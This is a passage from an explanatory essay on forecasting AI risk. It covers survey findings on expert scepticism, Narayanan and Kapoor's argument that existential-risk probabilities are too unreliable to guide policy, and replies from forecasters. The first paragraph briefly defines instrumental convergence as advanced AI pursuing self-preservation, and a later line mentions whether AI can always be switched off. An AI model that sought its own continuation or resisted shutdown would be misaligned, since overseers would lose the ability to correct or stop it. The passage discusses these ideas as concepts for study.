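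Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. The study can't establish this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Some of the links are also weak. Knowing about "instrumental convergence" (the idea that advanced AI would pursue goals such as self-preservation whatever its main purpose) had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risk, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the concept, but in the detailed results 21% knew it fairly well or well, and 37% knew at least a little about it.

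Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and found no clear effect on their opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result is consistent with that of the eight-week project. Organisers who want to understand a divided panel may learn more by asking about underlying beliefs, such as whether an AI system can always be switched off, than by extending the debate.

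### Whether governments should use these numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument partly on a comparison with better-understood risks. They point out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids partly from physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting numbers mislead policymakers, because people assume that a precise figure has a method behind it.

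Their argument is also about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and "experts said 10%" isn't enough if the experts can't justify that number. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden many people and companies because of a speculative risk. They don't object to forecasting in general, or to companies and researchers using forecasts of AI risk for their own purposes.

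How far this applies to governance forecasts depends on the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor rank events by how reliably past experience predicts them, from coin tosses, where it is a very reliable guide, through car accidents and geopolitical events to extinction from AI. A forecast that a government will block a model's release by 2030 belongs with the geopolitical events, because governments have restricted products before and forecasters can study when and why.

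Forecasts of who will control AGI have weaker precedents than estimates of car accident risk, which the choice of data might change by only 20% or so. The two counts of government control over important technologies gave 28% and 59%, partly because they asked different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful precedent for estimating the chance that anyone will build superintelligent AI. A conditional forecast such as the workshop's 34% avoids part of this problem, because participants didn't have to estimate whether the system would arrive, but they still had to guess how officials would react to something no official has faced.

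Forecasters defend their work on several grounds. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who popularised superforecasting and a co-author of *Roots of Disagreement*, argues that even apparently unique events can belong to a wider class. Greece's possible exit from the euro, for example, could be treated as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. Grace and colleagues accept that there is no established way to make good predictions about AI, and conclude that people must combine several unreliable methods, including expert opinion. Sarma and colleagues think some inputs, such as trends in computing power, are informative about the near term. For the longer term, they rely on their comparison with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a scenario without first agreeing on its probability.

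That last defence makes the exact forecast much less important, because officials who plan this way don't need to know whether the figure is 13% or 40%. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project argued similarly that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. This answers the objection only if the 1% has some basis, and Narayanan and Kapoor would ask why it isn't one in a million.

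The objection is strongest where a policy is costly and depends on the exact probability. Whether the chance of a national project is 13% or 40%, a government could reasonably hire specialists who can inspect frontier models. But a government that wanted to take over a company because forecasters thought a rival power was about to do the same would have to defend the forecast to the company's owners and the public, and no existing panel could give it a figure reliable enough for that.
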